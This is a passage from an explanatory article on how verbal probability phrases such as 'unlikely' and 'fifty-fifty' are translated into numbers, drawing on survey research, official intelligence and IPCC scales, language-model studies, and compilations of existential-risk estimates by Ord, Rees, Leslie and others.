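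That spring, officers whom the chiefs sent to inspect the exiles' training camp put the odds against surprising Castro at about 85 to 15, and reported that the effort would fail without surprise. By their estimate, the chance of surprise was about 15%, and the chance of success could be no higher. Bates and Rosenbloom say that the chiefs apparently did not consider this a serious danger, and that the chiefs' next report to Kennedy was again fairly optimistic. Clearer wording would have helped Kennedy only if the chiefs had believed the number and passed it on.

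### How researchers find the number behind a word

In the simplest method, direct translation, people read a phrase and write down a percentage, and researchers take the mean or median. A second method also asks for a range. For example, Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, asked people for their best estimate of the probability an analyst had in mind, then for the lowest and highest probabilities the analyst might conceivably mean.

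Both methods still treat a word as if it covered its range evenly. In 1986 Thomas Wallsten, David Budescu and colleagues described a finer method. They asked how well each probability fits a word and recorded the answers as a membership function, a curve that runs from 0 (the word doesn't fit at all) to 1 (it fits perfectly). Suppose that for some reader "unlikely" fits 20% best, fits less and less well on either side, and doesn't fit 0% or anything from 50% upwards. If the curve consists of two straight lines, then for a probability of p per cent it is

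μ(p) = p/20 for p from 0 to 20
μ(p) = (50 − p)/30 for p from 20 to 50

with μ(p) = 0 above 50. These values are invented for illustration, and real curves needn't be straight. They give:

| Probability | How well "unlikely" fits |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.005 |
| 1% | 0.05 |
| 5% | 0.25 |
| 10% | 0.5 |
| 20% | 1 |
| 35% | 0.5 |
| 45% | 0.17 |
| 50% | 0 |

A compiler who has the whole curve can still reduce it to one number in several ways. One is to take the peak, which is 20%. Another is to take the midpoint of the range where the word fits at least half as well as it does at the peak. That range runs from 10% to 35%, so its midpoint is 22.5%. A third is to average all the probabilities, weighted by how well the word fits each, which gives (0 + 20 + 50)/3, or 23.3%. The results differ by only a few points, but the decimals in the last two come from the method rather than the reader.

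The curve also shows why a word can describe a risk poorly without being false. "Unlikely" hardly fits a risk of 1 in 1,000 for this reader, who would expect "very unlikely" or something stronger. But if a speaker said that extinction by asteroid was unlikely, the reader probably wouldn't call the statement false.

Averages across many people look more exact than the individual answers behind them. The most recent large collection is a 2022 meta-analysis by Vogel and colleagues, which pools the results of earlier studies. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) reproduces its summary of 35 common expressions, which run in a roughly straight line from "impossible" to "definite", each with a mean and a 95% confidence interval. The interval shows how precisely the researchers know the mean, but not how far one reader's answer is likely to be from another's.

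Suppose 900 people translate "unlikely" into a percentage, and their answers have a mean of 25% and a standard deviation of 15 points. The standard error of the mean is 15/√900, or half a point, so the confidence interval runs from about 24% to 26%. But if the answers follow a bell curve, about a third of the people gave an answer below 10% or above 40%. Someone converting one author's "unlikely" needs the wider range of 10% to 40%, because a single author's meaning can differ from the average as much as a single respondent's.

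Pooling studies also involves conversions. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) combines several earlier studies into a table of human values. For "likely", one study gave a mean of 72%. Another gave a range from 55% to 85% for the middle half of its answers, and the authors used the midpoint, 70%. A third had asked people to answer on a scale from 1 to 7, which the authors stretched to run from 0 to 100%, so a respondent who chose whole points could say 0% or 16.7% but nothing in between. The authors then averaged the results, partly weighting them by how prominent each study was. This may be adequate for "likely", but a scale whose first step is 16.7 points wide can't contribute much for phrases near zero, where catastrophe estimates tend to lie.

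### Official scales

A compiler doesn't need averages if the estimator followed a published translation scale, since the scale already defines its words. Many organisations have adopted such scales as a compromise between words and numbers. Mandel and Irwin cite several studies that found people prefer to give probabilities in words but to receive them in numbers. One suggested reason for preferring to give them in words is that words are harder to prove wrong.

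NATO's intelligence doctrine uses a five-step scale. The scale in the US intelligence directive ICD 203, issued in 2015, has seven steps, as does the probability yardstick that British intelligence assessors use. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has its own scale for scientific findings. The table compares the percentages for "unlikely" and anything less likely on each scale, with Kent's first.

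| Scale | "Unlikely" | Next step down | Lowest step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kent | 20% to 40% | "almost certainly not", 2% to 12% | the same |
| NATO | 10% to 40% | "highly unlikely", under 10% | the same |
| ICD 203 | 20% to 45% | "very unlikely", 5% to 20% | "almost no chance", 1% to 5% |
| UK yardstick | 25% to 35% | "highly unlikely", 10% to 20% | "remote chance", up to 5% |
| IPCC | 0% to 33% | "very unlikely", 0% to 10% | "exceptionally unlikely", 0% to 1% |

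An event with a 15% chance is "unlikely" by NATO's scale, "very unlikely" by ICD 203 and "highly unlikely" by the UK yardstick. An event with a 42% chance is "unlikely" only by ICD 203. The five scales' ranges for "unlikely" overlap only between 25% and 33%. This excludes 20%, the answer that the CIA's respondents gave most often, which is "highly unlikely" by the UK yardstick.

The IPCC's ranges also overlap, unlike those of the other scales, so "unlikely" includes everything that is "very unlikely". A writer who says "unlikely" on the NATO scale has ruled out 5%, but on the IPCC scale has said only that the probability is no more than 33%. The midpoints are 25% for NATO and 16.5% for the IPCC, but the IPCC range is closer to an upper limit than to an estimate.

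The scales are much less useful for small risks. In NATO's vocabulary, Ord's total of 1 in 6 and his 1 in 10 for unaligned AI would both be "unlikely". The other nine estimates in the previous section's table would all be "highly unlikely", from engineered pandemics at 1 in 30 to asteroids at 1 in a million. The first of these is more than 33,000 times as large as the last. ICD 203 starts at 1%, so it has no term for a risk of 1 in 1,000. The IPCC's lowest term covers that risk, along with every other risk under 1 in 100.

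Mandel and Irwin note that the midpoint of a range is the best single figure if the probabilities within it are spread symmetrically, which gives 5% for NATO's "highly unlikely". Ord's asteroid estimate, described as "highly unlikely" and then converted back to 5%, would come out 50,000 times too high. The assumption of symmetry is the weak point, because if "highly unlikely" covers risks of every size down to one in a million or less, the midpoint is a bad guess for most of them.

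The UK's National Risk Register, in its 2023 edition, sorts its scenarios into five numbered likelihood bands, the lowest of which covers anything under 0.2%, or 1 in 500. It therefore puts 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 in different bands, while no scale in the table has separate terms for them. But 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a million still fall in the same band.

### How much does a coarse scale cost?

People who prefer words to percentages often say that finer distinctions are meaningless. Friedman and colleagues cite a textbook for intelligence analysts that doubts whether moving from 6 in 10 to 7 in 10 expresses anything more than stronger conviction. The US National Intelligence Council said in 2007 that precise numbers "would imply more rigor than we intend".

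Friedman and colleagues tested this with 888,328 forecasts from a tournament in which people estimated the chances of events such as a North Korean nuclear test before a given date. The forecasts came from 1,832 people and covered 380 questions between 2011 and 2015. The researchers rounded the forecasts to match common ways of expressing probability, including the seven steps that US intelligence analysts use, and found that rounding consistently made them less accurate. The result held under different scoring rules and didn't depend on the forecasts closest to 0% or 100%. So forecasters can make finer distinctions than "unlikely" and "very unlikely", and converting their numbers into words loses useful information.

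That is good evidence about questions whose answers arrive within months or a few years. It is weaker evidence about catastrophes, partly because of how forecasts are scored. The Brier score, a common measure of forecasting accuracy, is the squared difference between the forecast and what happened, counting 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. If the true probability is p and someone forecasts m, the expected score gets worse by (m − p)². Replacing 38% with NATO's midpoint of 25% worsens the expected score by 0.13², or 0.0169. Replacing one in a million with 5% worsens it by only 0.0025, about a seventh as much, even though the second error multiplies the probability by 50,000. Someone who made that error when deciding how much to spend on asteroid defence, by multiplying the probability by the loss, would overestimate the expected loss by the same factor.

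### Do people follow the scales?

An organisation can publish a scale without its writers using it. Friedman and colleagues give the example of the US intelligence assessment of Russian interference in the 2016 presidential election, which includes a chart of fourteen probability terms in seven groups but uses none of them in its key judgements. The writers instead stated those judgements with "high confidence" or "moderate confidence". In principle, confidence describes how good the basis for a judgement is, not how likely the event is. A person can be highly confident that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. A compiler who used the chart to convert "high confidence" into a percentage would be mistaking confidence for probability.

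Readers don't follow the scales very well either. Budescu and colleagues showed people sentences from IPCC reports in 2009 and asked what probability the authors had in mind. As Mandel and Irwin describe it, one group had no guidance and another could consult the IPCC's table whenever they liked. Even with the table available, people's answers often differed from the official meanings. They also tended to lie too close to the middle of the scale, so that "very unlikely" came out as more likely than the IPCC meant. A later replication covered 24 countries and 17 languages, so the problem isn't peculiar to English. (Printing the number next to the word helped, which a later section takes up.)

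How badly readers do depends partly on how researchers measure agreement. The strictest method is to check whether a reader's best estimate falls inside the official range. Another is to measure how far the estimate is from the midpoint of that range. A third is to compare the reader's range with the official one, and here two reasonable formulas can give very different results. Suppose a reader thinks NATO's "unlikely" means 5% to 30%, when it officially means 10% to 40%. The two ranges share the 20 points from 10% to 30%. Wintle and colleagues, who studied the US intelligence scale in 2019, divided the shared part by the whole span of both ranges, which here gives 20/35, or 57%. Mandel and Irwin divided it by the reader's own range, which gives 20/25, or 80%.

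Mandel and Irwin prefer their formula because the older one lowers people's scores for being precise. A reader who takes "even chance" to mean 45% to 55% is within NATO's range of 40% to 60%, but scores only 50% by the older formula. When Mandel and Irwin used their formula to reanalyse the data from Wintle and colleagues, agreement was higher, but the comparison between formats didn't change, and words alone still did worst.

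Their own experiment, with 1,202 participants in Canada and the United States, casts doubt on the scales. Participants first saw NATO's table and then a forecast about 1,000 displaced civilians, such as "It is unlikely that half of these civilians will survive". Those who got the forecast only in words agreed less with the official meaning, on all three measures, than those who got the percentages. They also distinguished less between "likely" and "unlikely". They had seen the table minutes earlier, so newspaper readers who don't know that such a table exists can hardly be expected to do better.

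### Words with no scale behind them

Some risk ratings use terms that aren't in any of the scales in the table above, such as "low" and "very low". Anthropic rated alignment risk as "very low" in the system card for Claude Opus 5, the document on testing and risks that it published with the model in July 2026. In September it rated the same risk as "low" for Claude Opus 5.5.

If Anthropic used the words in the same way both times, it considered the newer model somewhat riskier. The two ratings by themselves don't show how much riskier, since they would fit a rise from 0.01% to 0.1% or from 2% to 4%. They also may not be probabilities. Organisations often rate a risk by combining how likely something is with how bad it would be, so a rating can rise because the possible harm has grown while the probability has stayed the same. Entering "very low" as 5% and "low" as 20%, by analogy with "very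 unlikely" and "unlikely", would imply a fourfold increase that Anthropic never stated.

### What language models make of the words

Compilers can now use a language model to do the converting, and several recent papers have compared models' answers with human ones. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) tested 19 commercial and open-source models on eleven expressions and compared the results with the human values that Mosteller and Youtz had gathered from 20 studies. One version of the test required only a single number, and the other also required an explanation.

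"Possible" varied more from model to model than any other expression, and it also gives people the most trouble. Asking for an explanation made each model's answers more consistent but increased the differences between models. If a compiler repeats a question to one model and keeps getting 15%, this is therefore very little evidence that 15% is right, because a different model might give 30% just as consistently.

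The researchers also tested whether the models were consistent when translating words into numbers and numbers into words. Most were, but for a few the match was no better than chance. The two directions are separate skills, for people as well as models, so a person may translate "unlikely" as 20% and still describe a 20% chance as "a real possibility".

*Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* goes in the reverse direction, from percentages to words. It estimates how confident a model is in an answer, then has the model use a matching phrase, based on the human averages of Vogel and colleagues. A reader who converts the phrase back into a percentage may get something near the original number if their interpretation is close to average. A reader who takes "unlikely" to mean 5% or 40% will be misled even if the model's confidence was exactly right.

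## What a word says besides a number

Each table in the previous section gives "unlikely" a single percentage, whether it describes rain or human extinction. But the number readers take from a phrase varies with what the phrase describes, and two phrases to which they would assign the same number can still lead them to different decisions.

### The same word about a worse outcome

People tend to attach a higher number to the same probability phrase when it refers to a more serious medical condition, which psychologists call the severity effect. Weber and Hilton (1990), in *Contextual Effects in the Interpretations of Probability Words*, studied how people interpret such phrases in medical predictions. In a scenario from Patt and Schrag (2003), *Using Specific Language to Describe Risk and Probability*, a doctor mentions a "slight chance" of a condition, either warts, ulcers or skin cancer.

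The clearest figures come from an experiment in *Tactful or Doubtful?* (Bonnefon and Villejoubert, 2006), which asked 810 adults in France to imagine their family doctor telling them that they would "possibly" suffer from insomnia soon, and also that they would "possibly" suffer from deafness. Both conditions had an incidence of around 4% in France. For each condition, participants rated how well 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% matched what the doctor thought. The best-fitting value averaged 59% for insomnia and 67% for deafness.

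The eight-point difference is small compared with the variation between participants, whose answers in each condition had a standard deviation of more than 30 points. But the difference is consistently in one direction, so asking more people would not remove it. Harris and Corner found the same kind of shift for environmental risks in 2011, again with equally common events.

### Base rates, caution and politeness

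People may adjust their reading of a phrase to the base rate, meaning how common the event is in general. Someone who hears that rain is "unlikely" may sensibly expect a higher chance of it in London than in Madrid. Wallsten, Fillenbaum and Cox (1986) tested this in *Base rate effects on the interpretations of probability and frequency expressions* by giving students matched forecasts that differed only in how probable the event was beforehand. The students gave higher numbers for neutral words such as "possible" and stronger ones such as "usually" when the base rate was higher.

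Base rates affect interpretation, but they don't explain the severity effect well. Serious illnesses are usually rarer than mild ones, which should lower the number people assign. In the French experiment the two conditions were equally common, although the participants may not have known that.

Another explanation is that readers guess high because guessing low would cost them more. Suppose a reader takes "unlikely" to cover 10% to 40%, with every value equally plausible, and suppose each point of underestimation costs k times as much as a point of overestimation. Raising the guess slightly is worthwhile as long as k times the chance that the true value lies above it exceeds the chance that it lies below. The best guess is therefore the point with a share of k/(k + 1) of the range below it:

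best guess = 10 + 30 × k/(k + 1)

If both errors are equally bad, k is 1 and the best guess is 25%. If underestimating is three times as bad, the guess rises to 32.5%. Weber and Hilton suggested a related but simpler "worry effect", in which severe events may draw people's attention to the higher probabilities a phrase allows.

Bonnefon and Villejoubert propose politeness as the explanation instead. A doctor who says that a patient will "possibly" go deaf may be fairly sure of it and want to soften the news. People often do this, for example when they tell a friend that bad breath is "possibly" why others avoid him. In one sample of American English that the paper cites, 39% of probability terms were used to spare somebody's feelings or dignity rather than to express a likelihood. Softening is more appropriate for worse news, so more listeners should suspect it when the condition is as serious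 as deafness.

The experiment tested this by asking participants whether the doctor had said "possibly" out of uncertainty or out of tact. For deafness 60% chose tact, against 17.4% for insomnia. The average best-fitting percentages were:

| What participants thought the doctor was doing | Insomnia | Deafness |
|---|---|---|
| Expressing uncertainty | 57% | 55% |
| Being tactful | 71% | 74% |
| All participants | 59% | 67% |

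Within each of the first two rows, the illness makes little difference. If 60% of participants had also suspected tact about insomnia, the average for insomnia would have been 0.6 × 71 + 0.4 × 57, or about 65%, which would close most of the gap. The 295 people who thought the doctor was simply unsure about both conditions gave almost identical numbers, 57% for insomnia and 56% for deafness. If worry or caution explained the gap, these people should have given a higher number for deafness too, since they all considered it the worse news.

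Politeness is therefore the best-supported explanation for a doctor's "possibly", but it may not apply to every severe outcome. The question about tact came last, so some participants may have chosen "tactful" to make sense of a high number they had already given. They also had nothing to decide, and caution may matter more to someone who must choose whether to evacuate a town. Harris and Corner's result is also harder to explain by politeness, because a flood forecast doesn't threaten anyone's dignity the way a diagnosis can.

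None of these experiments used human extinction as the outcome. Its extreme severity should raise the number readers attach to a word, but it has never happened to humans, which may lower it. Readers may also suspect officials of softening their language to prevent panic. A compiler who wanted to correct the usual 20% for "unlikely" would therefore not know whether to raise or lower it.

### "It is unlikely, because …"

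Two phrases can also differ when readers give them the same number. People asked to continue the sentence "It is unlikely that the area will be flooded, because …" usually give a reason why it won't, such as its distance from the river. If the sentence is "There is a small possibility that the area will be flooded, because …", they usually give a reason why it might. The phrases differ in direction, which is positive for "a small possibility" and negative for "unlikely".

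In a lecture, Teigen (2025) recalled how he noticed the difference. He told people that forecaster A had called it "possible" that the oil price would reach $20 in October, while forecaster B had called it "not quite certain". Two thirds thought B had the higher probability in mind. He told another group that the price did reach $20 and asked which forecaster had been more right, and two thirds chose A. B should have scored better under any rule that rewards a higher probability for an event that happened. Teigen attributes the result to A's positive phrase, which pointed towards what happened. He and Wibecke Brun later turned sentence completion into what he calls an "acid test" for a phrase's direction.

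In *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (2025), Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues used a version of the test in which 301 people chose between a reason for a flood and a reason against it. In separate tasks, participants translated a phrase into a percentage, or judged whether a climate scientist who used the phrase in a televised discussion agreed with the other scientists.

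| Phrase | Average percentage | Chose a reason against the flood | Thought the scientist disagreed with the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Unlikely" | 18.7% | 91% | 53% |
| "The likelihood is low" | 17.7% | 86% | 35% |
| "A small probability" | 15.1% | 43% | 26% |
| "A small possibility" | 15.3% | 21% | 22% |

The percentages people give for these phrases don't differ reliably, but the reasons they give do. A phrase can point against an event without containing a negative, as "the likelihood is low" did when it led 86% to give a reason against. Direction also comes in degrees, since "a small probability" led 43% to give a reason against. In a second experiment with 481 people, "unlikely" had a higher average percentage than "a small possibility", 24% compared with 19%, so a compiler who looked only at the percentages would conclude that "unlikely" was the more alarming phrase. But 97% gave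 a reason against the flood after "unlikely", and only 20% did after "a small possibility".

People seem to choose a word's direction partly in response to someone else's estimate. Juanchich and colleagues cite an earlier finding that people more often described a 30% probability as "unlikely" after hearing an estimate of 50%, but as "a chance" after an estimate of 10%. A researcher whose P(doom) is 10% might therefore tell an audience that expects disaster that it is "unlikely", and a dismissive audience that there is "a real chance" of it. Someone who collected both remarks might record them as two different estimates, or conclude that the researcher had changed their mind.

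### Different advice at the same percentage

A homeowner who hears "there is a small chance that the slope will give way" might well ask an engineer to look at it. "It is unlikely that the slope will give way" sounds more like a reason to leave it alone. *Negations in uncertainty lexicon affect attention, decision-making and trust* (Juanchich, Shepherd and Sirota, 2020) cites Teigen and Brun's 1999 experiments among the evidence that negative phrases suggest to listeners that they needn't act.

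Juanchich, Shepherd and Sirota tested how the hint affects decisions with a role-playing game about landslides. Players evacuated less often when they read that a landslide was "unlikely", a negative phrase, than when they read that there was "a small probability" of one, a positive phrase. The positive wording made them less likely to miss a precaution they turned out to need. Players found the negative phrases more useful for deciding, perhaps because the advice in them was clearer. But they trusted the positive phrases more, and when a decision went wrong they put less blame on the people who had supplied the information.

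Either kind of phrase can be right. An unnecessary evacuation is also a mistake, and a writer who thinks a danger isn't worth acting on may choose "unlikely" for that reason. 20% is a fair translation of both phrases, but it leaves out the advice each one implies.

The evidence that direction affects worry is weaker. In one of the climate experiments, 802 people read a forecast about global warming reaching 3 °C and reported about the same concern whatever the wording. In a later experiment with 873 people, reported concern was higher after "a small probability" than after "unlikely". Direction may also matter less for very small risks. When Juanchich, Shepherd and Sirota compared "exceptionally unlikely" with phrases such as "an exceptionally small chance", in sentences about a student passing a test, they found no reliable difference in which outcome people focused on. If that holds for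 catastrophes, the choice of phrase would matter more for Ord's 1 in 10 for unaligned AI than for his 1 in 10,000 for supervolcanoes.

Replacing the phrase with a number doesn't make it neutral, because numbers have direction too. The experiment about 3 °C included a numerical version, and asked whether each forecast drew attention to the warming happening or not happening:

| Forecast | Focused on it happening |
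|---|---|
| "It is unlikely" to reach 3 °C | 34% |
| "It is likely" that it will not reach 3 °C | 39% |
| "There is a small probability" that it will reach 3 °C | 75% |
| "There is a 10–33% probability" that it will reach 3 °C | 79% |

Most readers understand a low percentage much as they understand "a small probability". A compiler who converts "unlikely" into "10–33%" may get the size right but turn a sentence about why something probably won't happen into one about why it might. Converting "a small probability" into a percentage changes the emphasis much less.

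### Leslie's encouraging 70%

A conversion can reverse the direction of a statement even when both versions are numerical. Leslie called the chance of survival "encouragingly high, perhaps as high as 70 percent". Aird lists this as a risk of extinction "At or above 30%", which is arithmetically correct but omits the reassurance.

Leslie's sentence reassures partly through the word "encouragingly", which has no numerical equivalent, and partly by naming survival rather than extinction. Someone asked to continue it with "because" might mention human adaptability or the prospect of settling other planets. After "the risk of extinction is at or above 30%, because" they would more likely mention nuclear weapons or engineered diseases. "As high as" also makes 70% sound like a lot of safety, while "at or above" suggests that the risk may be even higher. Teigen and Brun (2003) found that people rate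 positive phrases as more optimistic when the outcome is a good one, as survival is.

A reader who saw only the database entry would probably assume that Leslie wanted to sound an alarm, and perhaps he did. Few people would find a 30% chance of extinction encouraging, and the sentence comes from a book called *The End of the World*. He could have meant "encouragingly" sincerely, drily, or by comparison with gloomier forecasts. Only the surrounding pages could show which he meant, and Aird marks the book as one he had not properly read.

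Stuart Armstrong's estimate for AI was changed in the same way. According to Aird's notes, Armstrong said in a 2014 interview that humanity had a two-thirds chance of surviving, then adjusted this to 50% for superintelligent AI and 60% for AI in general. The entry gives the "chance of humanity not surviving AI" as "50, 40, or 33%". But Ord's 50% chance that humanity avoids every existential catastrophe and fulfils its potential is still given as the chance of a good outcome. Subtracting it from 100% would give the chance of falling short in some way, which needn't involve a catastrophe.

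Aird had a good reason to subtract, since a list of risks is easier to use if every row gives the chance of the bad outcome. No wording would have been neutral anyway. If he had listed chances of survival, Ord's total of 1 in 6 would have become an 83% chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, and Ord's warning would have been lost instead.

### When the outcomes come in sizes

Many forecasts concern an amount, such as how far the sea will rise or how many people a war will kill, rather than whether an event will happen. For these forecasts, researchers can ask people which amount is "unlikely". Teigen, Juanchich and Riege did this in 2013 and found that people tend to choose amounts beyond anything in the data, which researchers call the extremity effect.

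Juanchich and colleagues repeated the test with a graph that showed how many climate models projected each amount of sea-level rise. When asked to complete a sentence about an "unlikely" rise, 60% of participants chose a value that no model had projected. Only 11% did so when the sentence described "a small possibility" of a rise. Most participants answered all three comprehension questions about the graph correctly, and they chose the extreme values just as often as the rest, so misreading the graph doesn't explain the result.

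The same participants had put "unlikely" at 24% on average when they translated the word directly. When they applied it to a range of outcomes, most of them used it for something that happened in none of the models, and a translation table records only the direct translation. Jenkins, Harris and Lark found in 2018 that people still chose extreme values when "20% likelihood" appeared next to the word, which matters for the combined formats discussed in a later section.

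The effect probably reflects how people normally speak. Someone who says that a two-metre rise is "unlikely" is often dismissing a figure somebody else proposed, not picking out a value near the edge of the projections. Teigen, Juanchich and Løhre, in *What is a “likely” amount?* (2022), found that people similarly use "likely" for the most typical amount even if its probability is small, although on standard scales the word means a probability above roughly 60%. If 9 models out of 50 projected a rise of 60 centimetres and fewer projected any other value, people might well call 60 centimetres "likely" at a probability of 18%, which is lower than the 24% these participants gave for "unlikely".

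This confusion is especially likely with catastrophes because people often rank them by size. A nuclear war could kill anywhere from thousands of people to everyone alive, and extinction, at the far end of that range, is beyond anything in history. An expert who calls extinction by nuclear war "unlikely" may mean that it has a one-in-five chance, or may equally mean that no serious model produces it. In the second case, a compiler who enters 20% has turned a dismissal into one of the highest estimates on the list.

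### Is 70% always 70%?

Context affects how people interpret numbers as well as words. In *The interpretation of "likely" depends on context, but "70%" is 70%* (1999), Windschitl and Weber gave people numerical forecasts from experts and asked them to rate how certain the events seemed on scales without numbers. The ratings varied with the context. Patt and Schrag describe one such case, in which people remembered a numerical risk of malaria as higher for Calcutta than for Honolulu. Base rates don't fully explain this, because Windschitl and Weber found that how typical an event seemed of its setting could matter separately from how often people believed it happened.

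Comparisons also affect how large a risk seems. In *Context and the Interpretation of Likelihood Information*, Windschitl, Martin and Flugstad told people how common an invented disease was in two groups, such as women and men. The same rate among women seemed more worrying when the rate among men was lower. Similarly, a 5% risk from AI may look large beside a 0.0001% risk from asteroids, and modest beside another researcher's estimate of 50% for AI.

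Severity affects how people read numbers much as it affects how they read words. When people rated thirty hazards with probabilities of 1 in 10, 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000, they judged the same probability to be larger if the hazard could cause a catastrophe. Converting "unlikely" to 20% therefore does not entirely remove the influence of severity, because 20% may itself seem larger when the outcome is extinction.

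These findings only partly remove the advantage of numbers over words. In these experiments context changed how large or how certain a probability felt, but the expert's forecast was still 70%, and anyone could copy it into a list correctly. When the forecast is a word, context changes the number that the compiler enters. The malaria example is the closest to an exception, because people misremembered the figure itself, but they could have corrected it by checking what they had read. Someone who wonders whether a doctor's "possibly" meant 57% or 74% has no figure to check and has to ask the doctor.

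## Fifty-fifty, limits and comparisons: statements that give no exact probability

People often say "fifty-fifty" when they have no idea how likely something is. A compiler who then uses the odds formula to convert this to exactly 50% records an estimate that nobody made. The same can happen with a limit such as "no better than even", a comparison such as "less likely than an asteroid", or a remark about which risks are acceptable or which opinions are reasonable.

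### "Fifty-fifty" as "I don't know"

By the late 1990s, researchers had asked people in several surveys for the probability of fairly unlikely events, such as dying from breast cancer. Far more people answered exactly 50 than the rest of the distribution would suggest. Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin (1999), in *Fifty-fifty=50%?*, traced this "blip" to the way the surveys asked the question. When people had to supply their own number, some apparently wrote 50 as shorthand for "fifty-fifty", meaning they didn't know. The blip vanished when the researchers offered a scale marked with the possible answers.

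In *Verbal and numerical expressions of probability*, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2000) studied what makes people answer "50" more or less often, using a large sample of adolescents and adults. Children, less educated adults and people who were worse with numbers gave that answer more often. People also gave it more often for events they felt they couldn't control. They gave it less often when asked what percentage of a population would suffer some harm than when asked how likely the harm was for one individual.

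Both of the last two points are problems for questions about human extinction. Hardly anyone feels in control of it, and researchers can't ask what percentage of humanities will die out, because there is only one humanity.

Researchers can also ask people what they mean by 50%. Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2011), in *Measuring risk perceptions*, had 1,020 people judge their chance of living or dying in the next ten years, then say whether their number was a good estimate or whether they didn't know. People explained 50% as "don't know" more often than they did other numbers. Of 173 people who answered 50%, 67.1% said no one can know the chances, 13.9% said they had no idea, and the remaining one in five or so stood by 50% as an estimate.

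"No one can know the chances" is an ambiguous answer, though, because someone can believe that the true chance is unknowable and still think 50% is the best available guess. Ord would presumably agree with that answer about existential risk, and he still published a table of estimates. Clearer evidence is that "don't know" answers correlated more weakly with age, illness and visits to specialists, all of which ought to affect a person's estimate of their own survival.

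A marked scale reduces fifty-fifty answers less than the first study suggests. In *Measuring Subjective Probabilities*, Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2018) randomly assigned 5,366 Dutch adults to type a number, to click on a line running from 0% to 100%, or to click on the line and then adjust the answer under a magnifier. The line without the magnifier reduced the share of answers at exactly 50% by 10 percentage points. But it recorded clicks to two decimal places, so someone who aimed at the middle and hit 50.23% was not counted as answering 50%. When answers were rounded to whole numbers, the reduction was only 4 points.

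Citing earlier comparisons, Bruine de Bruin and Carman report that people who would have written 50 to mean "don't know" will probably choose any number when they answer on a line instead. The blip at 50 disappears, but the uninformed answers remain and are harder to spot. This did no measurable harm in the Dutch survey, because answers on the line matched people's health and behaviour at least as well as typed answers did.

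Gouret (2017), in *What can we learn from the fifties?*, found a way to identify some of the 50% answers that don't express a real probability. He used an American survey from 1999 to 2001 about how much $1,000 invested in shares would be worth a year later. Respondents gave the lowest and highest values they thought possible, then the chance that the investment would exceed various amounts. Someone who gives $600 as the lowest possible value should be almost certain that the investment will be worth more than $500, so an answer of 50% is inconsistent with that minimum.

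Gouret counted an answer as uninformative only when the mismatch was very large, yet at least 65% of the 50s were still uninformative. He advises against deleting all the 50s, because some contain information. Deleting them would also leave many uninformative answers in the data, since 50s made up at most 70% of the uninformative answers he identified.

These 50s matter most when somebody takes an average. Aird's database includes a question from the forecasting website Metaculus about whether no humans will be alive in 2100. In July 2019 the median answer was 1% and the mean was 8%. If everyone else had said 1%, one forecaster in seven answering 50% would have been enough to produce that mean:

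(6/7) × 1% + (1/7) × 50% = 8%

A few confident pessimists would have had the same effect, and may be the more likely explanation, because people who forecast as a hobby are probably good with numbers. The two averages aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

Researchers with a whole set of answers can correct for the excess 50s. Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues (2002) describe two procedures in *What Number is “Fifty‐Fifty”?* that estimate how many 50s a marked scale would have produced and redistribute the rest. They applied them to judgements by experts on groundwater pollution, so they evidently thought the problem affected experts as well as the public.

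Neither procedure can help with one person's "fifty-fifty" in an interview, so the compiler has to look at what else the person said. If someone breaks the 50% into parts, as Paul Christiano does by giving separate probabilities for extinction and for an AI takeover, it is probably an estimate. If the person says "fifty-fifty, who knows?", a range of 0% to 100% would be more faithful than 50%. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) allows its experts to give that range, which *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis* describes as "in effect complete uncertainty".

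### Rees's odds for civilisation

The best-known fifty-fifty estimate in this field comes from the cosmologist Martin Rees. In *Our Final Century* (2003), he put the odds that "our present civilisation on earth" will last until 2100 at "no better than 50-50", as quoted in Crispin Tickell's review, *A darker future for our pale blue dot*.

"No better than" makes this an upper limit on survival, so the chance that civilisation doesn't survive is at least 50%. Aird lists it as 50%, with "no better than fifty-fifty" in brackets. For John Leslie's similar statement, "perhaps as high as 70 percent", Aird keeps the limit and writes "At or above 30%".

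The row also gives the chance of survival in a list of risks. Nobody would notice, because the chance of survival and the risk are equal only at 50%. If Rees had said "no better than 60-40", the compiler would have had to choose between entering 60% for survival and 40% for the risk.

Dropping the limit probably does little harm, since Rees did so himself. In an interview published as Vision's *Our Fragile Future*, he explained the figure as a 50% chance of a setback to civilisation as bad as a catastrophic nuclear war. This also suggests that he meant "fifty-fifty" as a number and not as a way of saying he didn't know.

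The event has changed much more. Rees told Vision that he didn't mean the end of the world. On the Futures Podcast, in *Ensuring Humanity's Survival w/ Lord Martin Rees*, he said it was very hard to think of a catastrophe that would kill everyone, and that he preferred to talk about "extreme" rather than "existential" risks. Yet CSER's *Will humans wipe out humanity?* (2019) reproduces a passage in which The Economist wrote that his book put the risk of human extinction by 2100 at around 50%. Rees helped to found CSER, a Cambridge centre, so a reader who found the passage on its website would have good reason to trust it.

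The book's British subtitle, "The 50-50 Threat to Humanity's Survival", also substitutes extinction for the collapse of civilisation, so journalists aren't entirely to blame. A civilisation can collapse without the species dying out, so a 50% chance of collapse sets no lower limit on the chance of extinction, which Rees seems to have thought much smaller.

His entry has a large effect on the averages that somebody added to the May 2020 copy of Aird's database. The added columns convert his 50% over 97 years to 51.06% per century, by far the highest of the eight estimates in the average. Leaving it out lowers the mean from 18.2% to 13.5%. The median hardly moves, from 17.6% to 17.0%. A quarter of the average risk therefore comes from a figure that, by its author's own account, was about something less than extinction. (It could still count as an existential catastrophe if civilisation never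 recovered, but Rees gave no odds for that.)

### "Less likely than an asteroid"

An online table of P(doom) values lists about forty people, and several of them never gave a number in the remark that the table quotes:

| Person | Remark | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun, former chief AI scientist at Meta | "Less likely than an asteroid wiping us out" | <0.01% |
| Grady Booch, software engineer | As likely as all the oxygen in his room moving to a corner | about 0% |
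| Sam Altman, head of OpenAI | "Big enough to take seriously" | >0% |
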